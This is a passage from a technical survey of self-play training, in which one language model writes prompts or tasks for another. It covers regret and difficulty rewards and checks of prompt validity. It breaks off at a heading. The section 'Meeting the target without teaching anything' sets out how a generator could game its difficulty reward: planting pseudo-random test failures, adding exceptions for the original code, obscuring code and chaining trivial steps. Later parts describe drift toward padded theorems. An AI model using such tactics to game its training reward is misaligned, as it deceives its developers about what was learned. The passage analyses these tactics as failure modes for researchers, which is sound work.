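For a language model, the natural version is to sample several answers from the responder itself. With an exact checker, K samples and a solve rate of p, the expected score of the best answer is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the resulting regret estimates for six samples, subtracting either the average or the worst score from the best. Every prompt in the table is solvable, so the true regret is 1 − p.

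| Solve rate | True regret | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Both estimates correctly give an impossible prompt 0. But they also give almost 0 to a very hard but solvable prompt, even though its true regret is the highest in the table. With six samples, the first estimate peaks at a solve rate of about 0.3 and the second at 0.5. So under an exact checker, sampled regret mostly rewards intermediate difficulty, much like the p(1 − p) score.

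In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate of regret intended to find harder tasks. They point out that the usual estimates are high only where the agent does well at least some of the time, and so favor tasks it already solves often. Their estimate uses the agent's running prediction of its reward. If the agent predicts a high reward halfway through a maze and then gets nothing, the shortfall counts as regret, even if the agent has never done well on that maze.

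The agent's predictions can be too optimistic, including on impossible mazes, which could then score very highly. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved in its attempts. In their tests, the complete estimate did better than the older ones, most clearly in mazes where the agent needs a key to open a locked door.

The rule can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is too hard for now. A prompt with a solve rate of 1% has a 92% chance of producing no correct answer in eight attempts, and it would take 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one. The loss may be temporary, because similar hard prompts will stop scoring zero if easier ones raise the responder's solve rate. But prompts that test a skill with no easier steps leading up to it might never earn the generator any reward.

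The rule also requires someone or something other than the responder to decide what counts as solved. Under majority voting, no prompt has a solve rate of zero, not even the marble question. A reward model's scores don't include a threshold for what counts as solved, so developers would have to choose one.

### eva

The fullest attempt to use regret in open-ended preference training is eva, by Ye and colleagues. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They state the goal as a bilevel objective, or two nested optimization problems.

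- The inner problem is ordinary preference training. Given a distribution of prompts, the responder maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.
- The outer problem is to choose the distribution of prompts, knowing that the responder will train on it. The ideal choice would make the responder as good as possible on the prompts that people will really give it.

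Nobody knows exactly which prompts people will ask, so Ye and colleagues replace the ideal outer goal with regret. If the responder's highest regret on any prompt is low, its regret on whatever people ask will also be low. This guarantee holds only for a solution of the full game with the true regret, but eva doesn't solve the full game and only estimates regret, using the responder's own samples scored by a reward model. When six answers score 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 10, the best minus the average is 4 and the best minus the worst is 6. Ye and colleagues subtract the average from the best score when the prompts change during training, and the worst score when they change only between rounds, because each choice gave better results in its setting.

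A round of the second kind has three steps before the responder trains.

1. Estimate. The responder writes six answers to each of 10,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes the regret estimate for each prompt.
2. Sample. The algorithm draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with chances proportional to their estimates.
3. Evolve. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts four times over. Some rewrites add constraints, detail or reasoning steps, and others change the topic. The new training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.

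The version that changes prompts during training does the same on a small scale. From each batch of eight prompts, it picks the four with the highest estimates and stores four rewrites of each. Later batches are half stored rewrites and half human prompts until the human prompts run out, then only rewrites.

The loop never trains the rewriter on regret or shows it the scores, and the rewriter's instructions are to write prompts that a person could understand and answer. These features and the mostly human-written starting prompts probably protect eva from impossible prompts more than the regret estimate does. Even an unanswerable prompt has a best and a worst answer, so its regret estimate is rarely zero, and a generator trained directly on that estimate could learn to write such prompts.

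The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A GPT-4 model compares the responder's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The starting model won 41.3% of the time. The table gives win rates after one round of training on human prompts, and after a second round on either eva's prompts or 10,000 new human ones. Each row uses a different preference-training algorithm.

| Algorithm | One round | Second round, eva | Second round, new human prompts |
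|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

With DPO, new human prompts would also have produced nearly all of the 8.5-point gain. The result is still useful because eva didn't need any new human prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the DPO model's score hardly changed, from 55.0% to 55.4%.

Ye and colleagues also ran the version that changes prompts during training, using the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. Training on 10,000 human prompts gave a win rate of 52.6%. With eva, the win rate was 57.3% for the same number of prompts and 62.4% for three times as many. Training on 60,000 human prompts gave 62.7%, so the larger eva run came close to that result with a sixth of the human prompts.

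The ablations are more informative about regret itself because Ye and colleagues changed only how the algorithm chose prompts to rewrite. These are the Arena-Hard results with DPO.

| Prompts more likely to be chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Large gap between best and worst answer | 60.1% |
| Large gap between best and average | 60.0% |
| Large gap between best and second best | 60.0% |
| High average score | 58.5% |
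| All equally likely | 57.5% |
| Low average score | 56.7% |
| High variance in scores | 54.8% |
| Small gap between best and worst | 52.3% |

Choosing prompts with low average scores is the selection equivalent of rewarding the generator for failure. It did no better than choosing at random, and favoring prompts with high scores did slightly better than either. With 500 test prompts and one random seed, differences of a point or two could be chance, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The 7.8-point difference between favoring large best-worst gaps and favoring small ones is much less likely to be chance. The poor result for variance is odd because variance and the best-worst gap both measure how spread out the scores are, but Ye and colleagues found that the two were only weakly correlated in their data.

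Rewriting mattered more than the choice of prompts. When the algorithm selected prompts by regret but didn't rewrite them, the win rate was 55.3%, 4.8 points lower than with rewriting. Selecting prompts by regret before rewriting them added 2.6 points over selecting them at random. Always taking the prompts with the highest estimated regret, rather than sampling in proportion to it, gave 59.5%. Three other rewriting methods gave between 57.2% and 60.6%.

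Over three rounds of eva with 10,000 prompts each, the win rate rose to 60.1%, 62.0% and 62.2%, with no sign of the decline seen in R-Zero. Two further rounds of DPO on new human prompts reached 59.8% and 61.2%. With 20,000 prompts per round, eva finished at 61.4% and DPO on human prompts at 46.8%. Both started from 53.2%, so 8.2 points of the 14.6-point gap come from eva's gain and 6.4 from an unexplained fall in the DPO run.

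## Does aiming for intermediate difficulty keep prompts useful?

Most loops that train a language model to write prompts reward prompts that the responder answers correctly some of the time, often aiming for about half, rather than trying to estimate regret. This target excludes trivial prompts and, with an exact checker, impossible ones. Other bad prompts can still meet it, because ambiguity, guesswork and pointless complication can also produce a solve rate of one half.

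### Why one half?

Suppose a checker gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and the responder is right with probability p. The average reward is then p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared reward is also p, and the variance is

p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance at solve rate p is p(1 − p). Its slope is 1 − 2p, so it peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is still about 0.19 at solve rates of 0.25 and 0.75, and it falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. This variance is usually called learnability.

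Variance matters because it determines the size of GRPO's advantages. In a group with solve rate p, their average size is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.87 when p is 0.25 and 0.6 when p is 0.1.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports GRPO training on 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages were all zero, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. This is a good reason to drop prompts at the extremes of difficulty, but it doesn't show that a solve rate of 0.5 is better than 0.2 or 0.8.

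Another argument treats p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. Their product is then the expected improvement. The score in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) is slightly different:

p · (p* − p)

Here p* is the best solve rate anyone could achieve on the task. Learnability, p(1 − p), is the same score with p* set to 1, which amounts to assuming that a perfect score is possible. For the question about this morning's coin toss, p and p* are both 0.5, so the score with p* is 0, while learnability is at its maximum. But p*, like true regret, is unknown for a new prompt.

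R-Zero's justification is the lower bound on the distance between the responder's policy and the optimal one. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same argument to keep only prompts of intermediate difficulty. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy makes every right answer e^(1/β) times more likely relative to the wrong ones. The distance to it, measured as a KL divergence, is exactly

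log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

The exact distance is zero when p is 0 or 1. R-Zero's bound, p(1 − p)/(2β²), approximates it well when β is large but isn't a true lower bound. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the bound is 12.5 but the exact distance is only 4.3. For that β, the exact distance peaks at a solve rate of about 0.1, and the peak moves lower as β shrinks. Maximizing the exact distance therefore often means choosing prompts much harder than those solved 50% of the time, which is R-Zero's target.

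At a solve rate of 0.1, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer and so provide no training signal, which is a practical reason to aim higher. A target solve rate of one half is a sensible compromise, but no theorem shows that it is optimal.

### Learnability in simulated environments

Researchers who train agents in simulated environments turned to learnability because their estimates of regret weren't working well. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates, MaxMC and PVL, on a robot navigation task. MaxMC compares the best score so far on a maze with the agent's predictions of its score. PVL averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted.

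Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 mazes, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favor mazes the agent could already solve. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to mazes the agent had mastered. They suspect that the agent predicts its scores badly because it sees only a small part of each maze.

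Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, uses the solve rate directly. With its default settings, it works like this.

1. Generate 5,000 random mazes and let the agent attempt them.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each maze and keep the 1,000 with the highest values.
3. Train the agent on batches that are half these mazes and half new random ones.
4. After 50 updates, discard the 1,000 mazes and start again.

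On single-robot navigation, agents from all the methods did about equally well on average but differed on their worst mazes. Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 solvable mazes, then retested it on those where it did worst. In the retest, agents trained with Sampling for Learnability succeeded more often than those trained with either regret estimate. The only method to match it selected mazes by 1 − p, which is close to the true regret when every maze is solvable, and Rutherford and colleagues gave that method only solvable mazes. When impossible mazes were included, it tended to select them and did poorly. Sampling for Learnability works without filtering out impossible mazes, because they have p = 0 and therefore score zero.

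This success came under favorable conditions. The mazes came from a random process that didn't learn, so a high score for a strange maze couldn't make the process generate more like it. The environments were also deterministic, with only success or failure as outcomes. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends learnability to graded scores by using the variance of the agent's returns, but this extension is also limited to deterministic environments.

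When chance or hidden information affects the result, as in Beukman and colleagues' T-maze, a task can keep the highest possible learnability even after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Variance in a reward model's scores may be an even weaker guide, since choosing prompts by that variance did worse than choosing them at random in the eva ablations.

The solve rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write levels for the game Craftax as Python programs, and used learnability to choose which earlier levels to modify or replay. Without a large enough bonus for completing a level's goal, the agent ignored the goal and collected easy rewards elsewhere, so a level could look too hard when the agent wasn't trying to complete it. They fixed this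 by making the bonus at least twice the agent's average score in the ordinary game.

### Reward shapes for language models

Systems that train language models to write tasks define the difficulty target in different ways. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator 1 point unless the responder's answers all agree or all differ. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to plant bugs in real software for the responder to fix, and favors bugs that the responder rarely fixes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for a generator that writes theorems. All three systems use programs or majority votes for scoring, so these results don't cover open-ended preference training.

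The table shows the reward each formula would give a valid task after eight attempts. The first column doesn't apply to R-Zero or to Chen and colleagues' reward, which rely on majority voting.

| Reward | 0 of 8 correct | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| R-Zero | – | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
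| Self-Play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.8 |
| Self-Guided Self-Play, before the quality score | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13, or 0 if among the easiest 30% | 0 |

The last two rewards seem to favor a solve rate as close to zero as possible. But a generator can't aim that precisely, because a task with a true solve rate of 1% will usually produce no successes in eight attempts and earn the lowest reward. In Self-Play SWE-RL, the expected reward for a valid bug with true solve rate p is

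1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which peaks at about p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues point out that this averaging makes different formulas behave much more alike than they look on paper.

The choice of formula may matter less than it seems, because training the generator sometimes adds little. Chen and colleagues tested this with two 3-billion-parameter models, one for mathematics and one for code. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

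| Test | Before training | Generator never updated | Generator updated every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming | 32.0% | 34.3% | 39.1% |

An untrained generator produced most of the gain in mathematics but only about a third of the gain in programming. Some of the mathematics gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning, since rewarding the responder only for putting its answer in the right format raised its score on linear equations to 55.3%. Each run's figure is its best test score over 100 training steps, so the results wouldn't reveal a decline later in the run.

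Chen and colleagues' programming reward has a loophole. The generator writes five tests for each problem and earns 1 point if the responder's program passes some but not all of them. If one test is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the generator gets full reward however good the responder becomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no safeguard to ensure that questions are reasonable.

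### Meeting the target without teaching anything

The answer to "How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20?" is 11 if the endpoints count and 9 if they don't. A responder that never miscounts but takes each reading in half of its ten attempts would give each answer five times.

Under R-Zero's rules, p is 0.5, so the question gets the full uncertainty reward of 1 and passes the filter. If the pseudo-label is 9, the responder trains to answer 9, which teaches it to prefer one reading of "between" but nothing about counting.

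Ten answers won't always split evenly, but the question averages about 0.75 over all the possible splits, the same as a well-posed question that the responder gets right half the time. An exact checker with 9 as its reference answer would produce the same scores. No formula that uses only the solve rate can distinguish the two questions.

Once the responder consistently interprets this question one way, the generator gets little reward for it. But the generator can then find another ambiguity, which may be easier than writing a good problem for a responder that keeps improving.

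One of Chen and colleagues' sample problems may have this flaw. After 20 training steps, their generator wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which they present as an example of a suitably harder problem. The value is about 235.69, but the responder dropped the fraction and answered 235. In other attempts it might round up or keep the decimals, and the vote would then split over how to report the answer.

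Wei and colleagues take the argument further. If the generator can set the solve rate itself, it can earn the highest expected reward forever, however much the responder learns. In game theory, this is a dominant strategy, meaning one that works best whatever the other player does. They also show how the generator could get around increasingly strict rules.

- If the generator writes the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the ideal probability.
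- If the tests must give repeatable results, it can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the responder's program. The same program then always gets the same result, but different programs get different ones.
- If the original, bug-free code must pass, it can add an exception for that exact code.
- If it can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the software and obscure the whole codebase so that the responder can't find it.

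Wei and colleagues concede that this strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the responder could still lower the solve rate by breaking more code, but the responder has no incentive to do so. They also note that even a very capable generator might not find such a strategy if it didn't know how its training worked. They don't report seeing it in their experiments.

Their "tunnel-vision" case needs no such tricks. A generator can pick one kind of task and adjust a single setting, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem, to keep the solve rate near its target. It can also chain tasks together. Suppose the responder gets a certain kind of step right 80% of the time and fails the whole task if it gets any step wrong. A chain of 6 steps then has a solve rate of 26%. When the responder improves to 90% per step, a chain of 13 gives 25%, and at 95%, a chain of 26 gives 26%. Every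 task is valid and has an exact answer, and the solve rate stays near the target, but the responder practices only one skill.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend against training the generator for long enough to find its best strategy. Their experiments suggest that this would reduce performance only slightly. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to plant and fix bugs, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, by 10.4 points. When they rewarded the generator only for producing a valid bug and ignored the solve rate, the results were almost as good.

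They suggest that the generator can't learn much about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The two roles also share weights, so the generator changed as the responder learned, even without this feedback. The runs lasted 150 training steps, and a difficulty reward might have more effect, good or bad, in longer runs.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, with 200 rounds of self-play in formal mathematics. Problems and proofs are written in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step, so a wrong proof can't count as correct. The aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems, from school to undergraduate level. The researchers had removed problems that other provers found easy, that a prover disproved, or that GPT-5 mini judged impossible.

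The Self-Guided Self-Play system has a generator, a responder and a judge called the Guide. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The generator and responder then learn separately, while the Guide is frozen after brief training in the required output format. Each round has four steps.

1. For each target that the responder hasn't yet solved, the generator writes one related but simpler theorem.
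2. The responder attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The responder trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time, and the generator trains on the reward below.

reward = difficulty score × Guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − p. It drops to 0 if the responder never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide score combines relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and whether any premises are redundant (0 or 1):

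Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score can't go below 0, and it is automatically 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem that the responder proves once in eight attempts, with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises, has a difficulty score of 0.875 and a Guide score of 6, so its reward is 5.25. If its conclusion were a tangle with complexity 3, the reward would be 0. (The algorithm then rescales the rewards within each batch.)

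After 6.3 million attempts, the system's 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could solve in four attempts per target. The share of targets the system would solve with unlimited computing, estimated by fitting a curve to its results, was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, but it had 8 million attempts and the ordinary run had only 4 million.

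Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system.

| Version | Generator sees unsolved targets | Generator learns | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with a fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second, with a fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Third, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
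| No targets | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the Guide, the generator began drifting after about 4 million attempts toward theorems with long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". Eventually, over 80% of its conclusions contained an "or", compared with fewer than 10% in the target problems, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

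The "or" clauses probably helped the generator control difficulty. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding irrelevant clauses to a true theorem keeps it true but makes the responder work out which part to prove. This is close to Wei and colleagues' tunnel-vision case. Lean accepted proofs of every theorem the responder trained on, so exact checking didn't prevent the drift.

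The generator without the Guide also gave the responder far more solvable theorems to train on, yet the responder solved fewer targets. Similarly, the generator in the version without targets wrote plenty of suitably difficult theorems, but they did not help at all. Both versions would have ranked above the full system by number of usable training problems.

The Guide's effect on the final result is much less certain than its effect on the theorems. The fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 points. Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for their main run 100 times, each time using a random half of the data, and the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both ceilings are that uncertain, the uncertainty in their difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference. The full system was ahead at every stage of training, which is some evidence that the Guide helps, but the totals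 are cumulative, so an early lead tends to persist.

The version without the Guide also did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though its generator wrote strange theorems. Showing the generator the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more than judging the quality of its theorems.

The Guide's instructions also specifically penalize conclusions with many unrelated "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues wrote these instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and looked for flaws. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen 7-billion-parameter judge can suppress a failure its developers have already seen, but not that it would detect a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems would require a Guide that keeps learning.

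Freezing the generator prevented the drift, but the responder soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen generator wrote, which left it fewer and fewer to learn from.

### When the responder stops varying its answers

The solve rate depends on how hard the prompt is and how varied the responder's answers are. A responder that writes the same proof eight times gets either all eight right or all eight wrong. Every problem then has a solve rate of 0 or 1, and a generator with a difficulty target gets no reward, whatever prompts it writes.

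Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the responder with CISPO, a group-relative algorithm similar to GRPO. The responder's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, fell rapidly. Solve rates bunched at 0 and 1, so the generator had almost no reward to learn from, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO with no generator. Their main run used an algorithm that learns only from correct proofs of harder problems. With that algorithm, entropy stayed stable and the generator kept learning. They suggest that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty might make CISPO usable too.

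### Poor questions at exactly 50%

*CasePlay* (2026) directly measures how often prompts at the difficulty target are poor. It studies models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with a generator that writes multiple-choice medical questions from published case reports. For the measurement, a judge scored questions from an earlier system, SPICE, that the responder had answered correctly exactly half the time. The scores were based on whether a question required combining several clinical clues, how much reasoning it needed, and whether its wrong options were plausible. Of these questions, 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower.

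Intermediate difficulty is especially easy to reach with multiple-choice prompts. If two of four options are absurd, a responder can rule them out without any information about the case and guess between the other two, which gives a solve rate of 50%.

*CasePlay* compared two training sets of the same size drawn from these 50% questions, one chosen at random and the other limited to questions with quality scores above 0.6. The random set raised the average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks from 63.1% to 63.5%, and the higher-quality set raised it to 64.3%. The second gain was three times as large, but both are small and *CasePlay* gives no margin of error.

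The difference was larger over a full training run. With the generator frozen, the average was 63.2%, hardly better than before self-play. Training the generator on difficulty alone gave 64.3%, and adding the quality scores to its reward gave 66.2%.

The responder itself was the judge in these runs. Its overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.71 with those of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but its scores for whether the wrong options were plausible had a correlation of only 0.63. Giving quality some weight also raised the share of questions of intermediate difficulty, which the responder answered correctly sometimes but not always, from 27% to 38%. With too much weight on quality, the generator wrote more complex questions that suited the responder less well, and accuracy fell.

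## How can a loop check that a generated prompt has an answer?

Both well-posed and ambiguous problems can have a solve rate near one half, so a loop needs a separate check to keep unanswerable prompts out of training. The most reliable checks compare the prompt with something outside the responder, such as the output of a program or the text of a document. When no such reference exists, developers must rely on a model's judgement, often the responder's own. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, code and factual questions.

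### How often models write flawed problems

In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, challenge each other with puzzles. In each round, one model writes a Python function that returns true or false and supplies an input that should make it return true. If that input doesn't work, the puzzle's writer loses the round. Otherwise, the opponent has to find an input that works.

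Of nearly 13,000 puzzles, 28.2% came with a sample solution that didn't work, for example because the model made an arithmetic slip or misjudged how Python behaves. Opponents solved another 55.6%, which left only about 16% that were both valid and hard enough to win. Gemini 3 Flash Preview got its own solution wrong for 51.2% of its puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only about 5%, but its puzzles were mostly easy, and opponents solved 82% of them.

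A puzzle with a wrong sample solution may still have a right one, so the 28.2% is not a rate of impossible puzzles. The duels also pushed the models to write puzzles at the edge of their ability. But a difficulty reward pushes a generator the same way, so developers who use a generator's own answers as labels should expect many of those labels to be wrong.

### Running a program

The rule in these duels is a strong validity check, because a working input proves that the puzzle has a solution. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a check that doesn't require the generator to know the answer. One model plays both roles. As generator, it writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. As responder, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Each program and input must pass three tests.

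1. The program runs without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of the packages on a list of unsafe ones.
3. A second run gives the same output as the first.

Missing information can go unnoticed in a word problem, but these tests detect it because a program that needs an undefined value crashes. Two runs can still miss occasional randomness. A program that returns one value 99% of the time and a different value otherwise would pass about 98% of the time.

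The check has a larger gap for tasks in which the responder reconstructs a program. Many programs fit any given set of examples, so the generator adds a message describing the intended one. The responder sees the message and half of the examples, and its program must also work on the hidden half. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message, so a task can pass even if its message is vague or false. Suppose the program squares numbers below 10 and returns 0 for all others. If the visible examples are 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 and the message is "Transforms a number", the responder can only guess that 12 gives 0. The generator earns 1 minus the solve rate, unless the responder always or never succeeds. If the message were so vague that the responder guessed right one time in eight, the generator would earn 0.875.

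Even so, Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks. They gave it only one task to start from, a trivial program.

Some mathematical problems can also be checked exactly. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a function to integrate together with its integral. A program then differentiates the integral and compares the result with the original function. Differentiating is much easier than integrating, so a generator can write a problem it couldn't solve and still supply a provably correct answer.

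The generator's reward is 1 minus the solve rate if the pair passes, and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same reward for failure that favoured impossible prompts, except that impossible prompts now get 0. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 28.8% to 51.0% on a set of competition integrals. R-Zero reached 31.9% in its first round and fell to 30.5% by its third. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the validity check, because Lai and colleagues also started from textbook problems and trained the responder on correct answers instead of majority votes.

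A formal proof gives the same certainty, but only once someone has found it. In Bailey and colleagues' system, a generated statement receives no reward until the responder proves it. This excludes false statements, but also true ones that the responder can't yet prove.

### Solving the question again with the sources open

A loop can check a factual question against the documents the generator used to write it. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The generator receives an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", searches for related facts, and writes a question that should have that answer. For Castle Drogo, it asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon whose architect also helped create the garden at Hestercombe House.

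Simple rules discard questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the generator wrote without searching. A model then tries to answer each remaining question using the documents that the generator found. If it gives the intended answer, the question passes. The responder then has to answer the question by doing its own searches, without being given those documents.

This check can miss a question with several right answers if the documents point to only one of them. The generator once wrote the question "Temptations singer" for the answer "Otis Williams". The Temptations have had many singers, but the documents were mostly about Williams, so a model that read them could give the intended answer. When the responder ran its own searches, it answered David Ruffin in one attempt and Otis Williams in another, so the question looks moderately hard by its solve rate.

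Lu and colleagues made such questions less likely to pass by mixing in documents from unrelated searches. "Who is the earliest-born individual?" has a clear answer with five biographies to compare, but the answer may change with more. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three benchmarks of general questions and four that require combining several facts.

| Training | General questions | Questions combining several facts |
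|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With the check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play barely changed the model's scores without the check, but adding the check raised scores on general questions by about 10 points, however many documents Lu and colleagues added. The scores in the last column go up and down with no clear pattern, so it is much less certain that the check helps with harder questions or that using exactly four documents is better.

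Lu and colleagues accept that the check also rejects some good questions. In one run, almost no questions passed at first and about half did by the end.

Lu and colleagues normally gave the generator a reward of 0 for a rejected question. When they changed this to −0.1, the share of valid questions fell towards zero and the generator's output became more random. The responder's training reward kept rising, but only because the responder was being trained on a small stock of old questions.

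Zhao and colleagues also penalize invalid prompts, but without this effect. The learning rule may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm subtracts an average from each reward, so a batch in which every proposal earns the same penalty produces no update. Lu and colleagues' generator is trained without subtracting an average. When nearly every question fails, its updates mostly push it away from whatever it has just written, without making any particular alternative more likely.

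### Agreement among sampled answers

R-Zero has no program or documents to check its questions against, and Li and colleagues found that its agreement filter raises the share of invalid questions. By round five, 39.5% of all generated questions were valid, compared with 27.64% of those that passed the filter.

Before the filter, 39.5% of the questions were valid and 60.5% were invalid, so the odds that a question was valid were 0.65. After the filter, 27.64% were valid and 72.36% were invalid, which lowered the odds to 0.38. Dividing 0.65 by 0.38 gives 1.7, so invalid questions passed about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. The percentages fit a sample of 200 questions in which 34 of the 79 valid ones (43%) and 89 of the 121 invalid ones (74%) passed. If those are the actual counts, the difference is far too large to attribute to chance.

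The filter selects for partial disagreement among the responder's answers, which ambiguous questions easily produce. It also drops valid questions that the responder nearly always answers the same way, or that are so hard that the answers are scattered. Requiring more agreement might remove more flawed questions, but it would also remove the hard problems that the responder most needs to practise. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove a question valid, because a responder can make the same unjustified assumption ten times.

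### Asking a model whether the question is valid

Models are only moderately good at spotting flawed questions. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 2,000 sound and 2,000 flawed mathematics questions, so guessing would score 50%. The best models scored about 76%. Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer in size to the models in most self-play experiments, scored 68% on simpler questions and 71% on harder ones. Being good at solving problems didn't guarantee being good at checking them, as the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 4 to 5 points lower than the general version. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current large models may do better.

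A loop can use a judge much stronger than the responder. Lai and colleagues did this for general mathematics, where no exact check was available, and their 4-billion-parameter responder's average score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%. According to Li and colleagues, the judge was GPT-5.4. With this approach, the loop depends throughout training on a model far more capable than the one it is improving.

R-Quest, the system Li and colleagues propose in *Questioning the Questions*, uses a strong model only before self-play begins. They first tested whether invalid questions do any harm. They had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the original set and another on the repaired set. The two copies did about equally well early on, but the one trained on the repaired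 set finished at 49.91 on the seven mathematics benchmarks. The other finished at 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17.

This is good evidence that invalid questions hold a responder back, but weaker evidence for filtering, because a filter would have deleted the 507 questions without replacing them. GPT-5.6-Sol may also have improved the questions in ways unrelated to validity.

#### How R-Quest learns to reject questions

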